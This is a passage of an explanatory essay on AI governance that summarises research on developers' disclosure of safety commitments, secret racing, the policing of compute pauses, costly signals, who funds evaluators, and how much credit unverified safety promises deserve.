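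Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 got zero, and none got more than two-thirds. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17% and its main text as 22.9%, but only the lower figure is possible, because the average would be just under 21% even if the other five companies had all scored two-thirds. Companies have good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of their defences would help thieves. But each of the three security criteria was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

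Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. Companies seem most willing to disclose information when disclosure is least harmful to their interests, though the scores don't show whether a company failed to act or was reluctant to disclose what it did.

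Early signatories scored much higher than late ones. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early companies' businesses better. Signing first may not have made companies more conscientious. Several later signatories mainly build on other companies' models, so a promise to guard frontier model weights means little for those that have no such weights.

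### When a rival's progress stays hidden

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may find out too late that it is in a race. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay in detection to their model of two firms. A firm that races in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

When the risk of disaster is low, pacing fails however short the lag is. When the risk is high, pacing can survive any lag, because each firm wants to stay at the safe level out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

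The earlier example for this model shows how the limit arises. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the safe level, and the other values stay the same. Pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. By the paper's formulas, racing in secret is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.38 if the rival takes 0.3 units of time to notice, and 0.41 if it takes 1 unit. Racing in secret becomes worth more than pacing at a lag of about 0.61 units, which is roughly the time a racing firm would need to multiply its profits by 3.4 if its rival stood still.

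Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking progress inside a company. This works only if the rival learns what they find. METR can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, so it could warn others fairly quickly. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to publish may know about a secret race for months without making pacing easier to sustain.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

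An agreement can also weaken while everybody obeys it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that pause capability research for 36 months. The follower is six months behind the leader. Both keep building data centres, and their compute doubles every six months.

At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed research would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the six-month gap because the follower gets most of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and fewer are left to copy as the gap closes. After a year, the follower would have four times as much compute and could catch up in 8.6 months. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months. The visible gap would still be six months, but the leader would have less time to discover the cheating and respond.

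Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances without being stopped in time gets 3.2. If it is caught in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. With a probability p of being caught, a country will comply if

2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p).

This requires p, the probability of detecting cheating, to be at least 32%. Deterrence therefore doesn't need near-certain detection, although at 32% a country that cheated would still get away with it about two times in three. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep p at 32%, which makes inspections cost more. Each country will pay at most 1.5 for them, the amount it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

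| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country | Gain left after paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which neither country would agree to pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8. The example stops there because the pause is due to end before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement couldn't start at all. If a country needed one month to restart its programme after discovering a breach, the agreement could last only until month 14.8 instead of month 18.9.

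These dates come from invented inputs. Gan writes that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and presents the dates as conditions for this example, not as forecasts. The example also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the same model, a leader that waited out the full pause would be overtaken temporarily but would still reach the most advanced stage first. If only that stage matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

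The threat to restart may not be believable either. The game uses milder risks than the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. Under the scenario's risks, a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Safety research gradually makes racing less deadly, so the agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10.

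The reason for the deadline is more reliable than its exact date. If compute grows during a pause, a cheater can start faster, so also capping compute growth would keep the catch-up time from shrinking. Plan A lets both countries keep building data centres during a long pause of about five years, so it would need monitoring that gets cheaper or faster throughout. Checking that both countries do the same safety research would also help by making cooperation more valuable. In Gan's example, this extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

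### Sacrifice as a substitute for proof

A developer that can't prove what it is doing may try to show its intentions by giving something up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this idea to a country that wants to convince its adversaries that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It lists four kinds of costly signal, all of which a developer could use.

| Kind of signal | How it works | What a developer might do |
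| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Breaking the promise becomes more expensive | Put down a deposit that it loses if it cheats |
| Sunk cost | The sender pays now and can't recover the money | Cancel a training run that it has partly paid for |
| Instalment cost | The sender commits itself to paying over time | Sign a ten-year contract for outside audits |
| Reducible cost | The sender pays now and can earn some of it back later | Build a secure testing centre and rent it to others |

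Patell and Guest expect two problems to weaken these signals. A country may become so powerful that a loss that looks large today no longer matters to it, and an aggressive country could pretend to be restrained until then. A country's leaders or their aims may also change. Both problems apply to companies too. A deposit of $1 billion would matter little to a developer that expected to dominate the world economy, and a new chief executive might not share the old one's intentions.

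Sacrifice has another weakness, which the example of the reciprocal B from before illustrates. If an honest A, which provides 6 units, convinces B that it is honest, B provides 4 units instead of 2. The 2 extra units are worth 1.34 to the honest A. They are worth 4.16 to an A that secretly provides nothing, because it has so little safety otherwise. A dishonest A would therefore make any sacrifice that an honest A would make, and B could not use the sacrifice to tell which one it faces.

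A signal is useful only if sending it is worse for a cheat than for an honest developer. Admitting evaluators to internal meetings meets this condition because an honest developer gives up some privacy, while a cheat risks exposure. Cancelling a profitable product does not meet it unless the product was part of the cheating.

Even a deposit depends on some verification, because a developer that cheats loses it only if somebody catches the breach. If A gains 0.44 by quietly cutting its contribution to 3.4 units and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the deposit has to be at least 4.4. Costly signals can make weak verification more effective, but they can't do much without any verification.

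### Who should pay for the checks

B would benefit from knowing in advance whether A will provide its 6 units. B could then buy nothing if A is honest and 4 units if A isn't, instead of 2.6 either way. With even odds that A is honest, this raises B's expected net gain from 3.61 to 4.36, so B should be willing to pay up to about 0.74 for a reliable answer.

An honest A does not want to pay to prove its honesty, because its net gain is 6.92 while B is unsure but falls to 4.75 once B trusts it and stops doing extra safety work as insurance. If B instead reciprocates A's effort, A gains from the proof and should be willing to pay for it. Voluntary funding of such proof will therefore leave gaps, particularly in the kinds of safety work where one developer's effort replaces another's.

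In Gan's agreement, each country pays for monitoring up front, and the one with less to gain can end the agreement by refusing to pay. Suppose the leader expects to win 55% of the control in a race instead of half. The follower then gains only 1.44 by cooperating, while the leader gains 1.56, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. If the leader paid part of the follower's bill, the agreement could last until about month 12 under the paper's formulas. Sharing the cost differently helps a little here, but much less than making monitoring cheaper.

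Money from the companies creates conflicts of interest. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, according to Reuters. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but it has told readers that free use of their products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, according to NPR. The consulting firm Accenture is providing embedded evaluators to Anthropic while another part of its business promotes Anthropic's tools.

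Public money would reduce this problem, but the United States provides very little. Lee and Hedlin write that its main federal centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute. A 0.1% charge on a company earning $65 billion a year would raise $65 million, more than four times the American centre's budget. The government could use this money to choose and pay evaluators itself, so that no company could reward a favourable report.

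Money wouldn't give evaluators access to models, however. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" because they decide who may test their models and for how long. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. Without such a law, a company could still give a well-funded evaluator only four days to test a model.

### How much credit an unchecked promise deserves

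Multiplying a promise by the chance that the developer will keep it is the simplest discount, but it overstates the promise's value when the hazard is shared. Suppose A promises 6 units of safety, with even odds of delivering all or none, so the discounted promise is 3 units. If B were certain of getting 3 units from A, it would add only 1. Faced with the risky promise, B adds 2.6, as it would if A were certain to deliver 1.4. The risky promise is worth less than half of its average because the first few units of safety matter most.

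Uniform discounts also put honest developers at a disadvantage. If everyone knows that outsiders will halve all unchecked claims, a developer that has done 4 units of work can claim 8 and get credit for 4, while one that has done 6 and claims 6 gets credit for only 3.

A stricter approach is to give no credit until somebody has checked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes such a rule in its draft treaty. If inspectors can't be confident that AI chips aren't doing forbidden work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. This gives developers a strong reason to help build better tests. But this approach is easier to apply to a ban than to a contribution, because a developer can't postpone all of its security work until someone invents a way to inspect it.

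Developers would also neglect work that earns no credit. If only published research counted, they would publish more and might spend less on protecting their models. An auditor can limit this by checking a random sample of private work, as long as the penalty for a false claim is large enough to make up for unchecked claims. Wang and colleagues suggest that commitments should specify in advance what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies could report after six months on what they have done.

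The safest course may be to exclude hard-to-verify work from the bargaining. Every developer would have to meet a minimum standard of security, but none could offer extra security in place of research that others can inspect. B would then still owe its 4 units of published work, whatever extra security it claimed to have.
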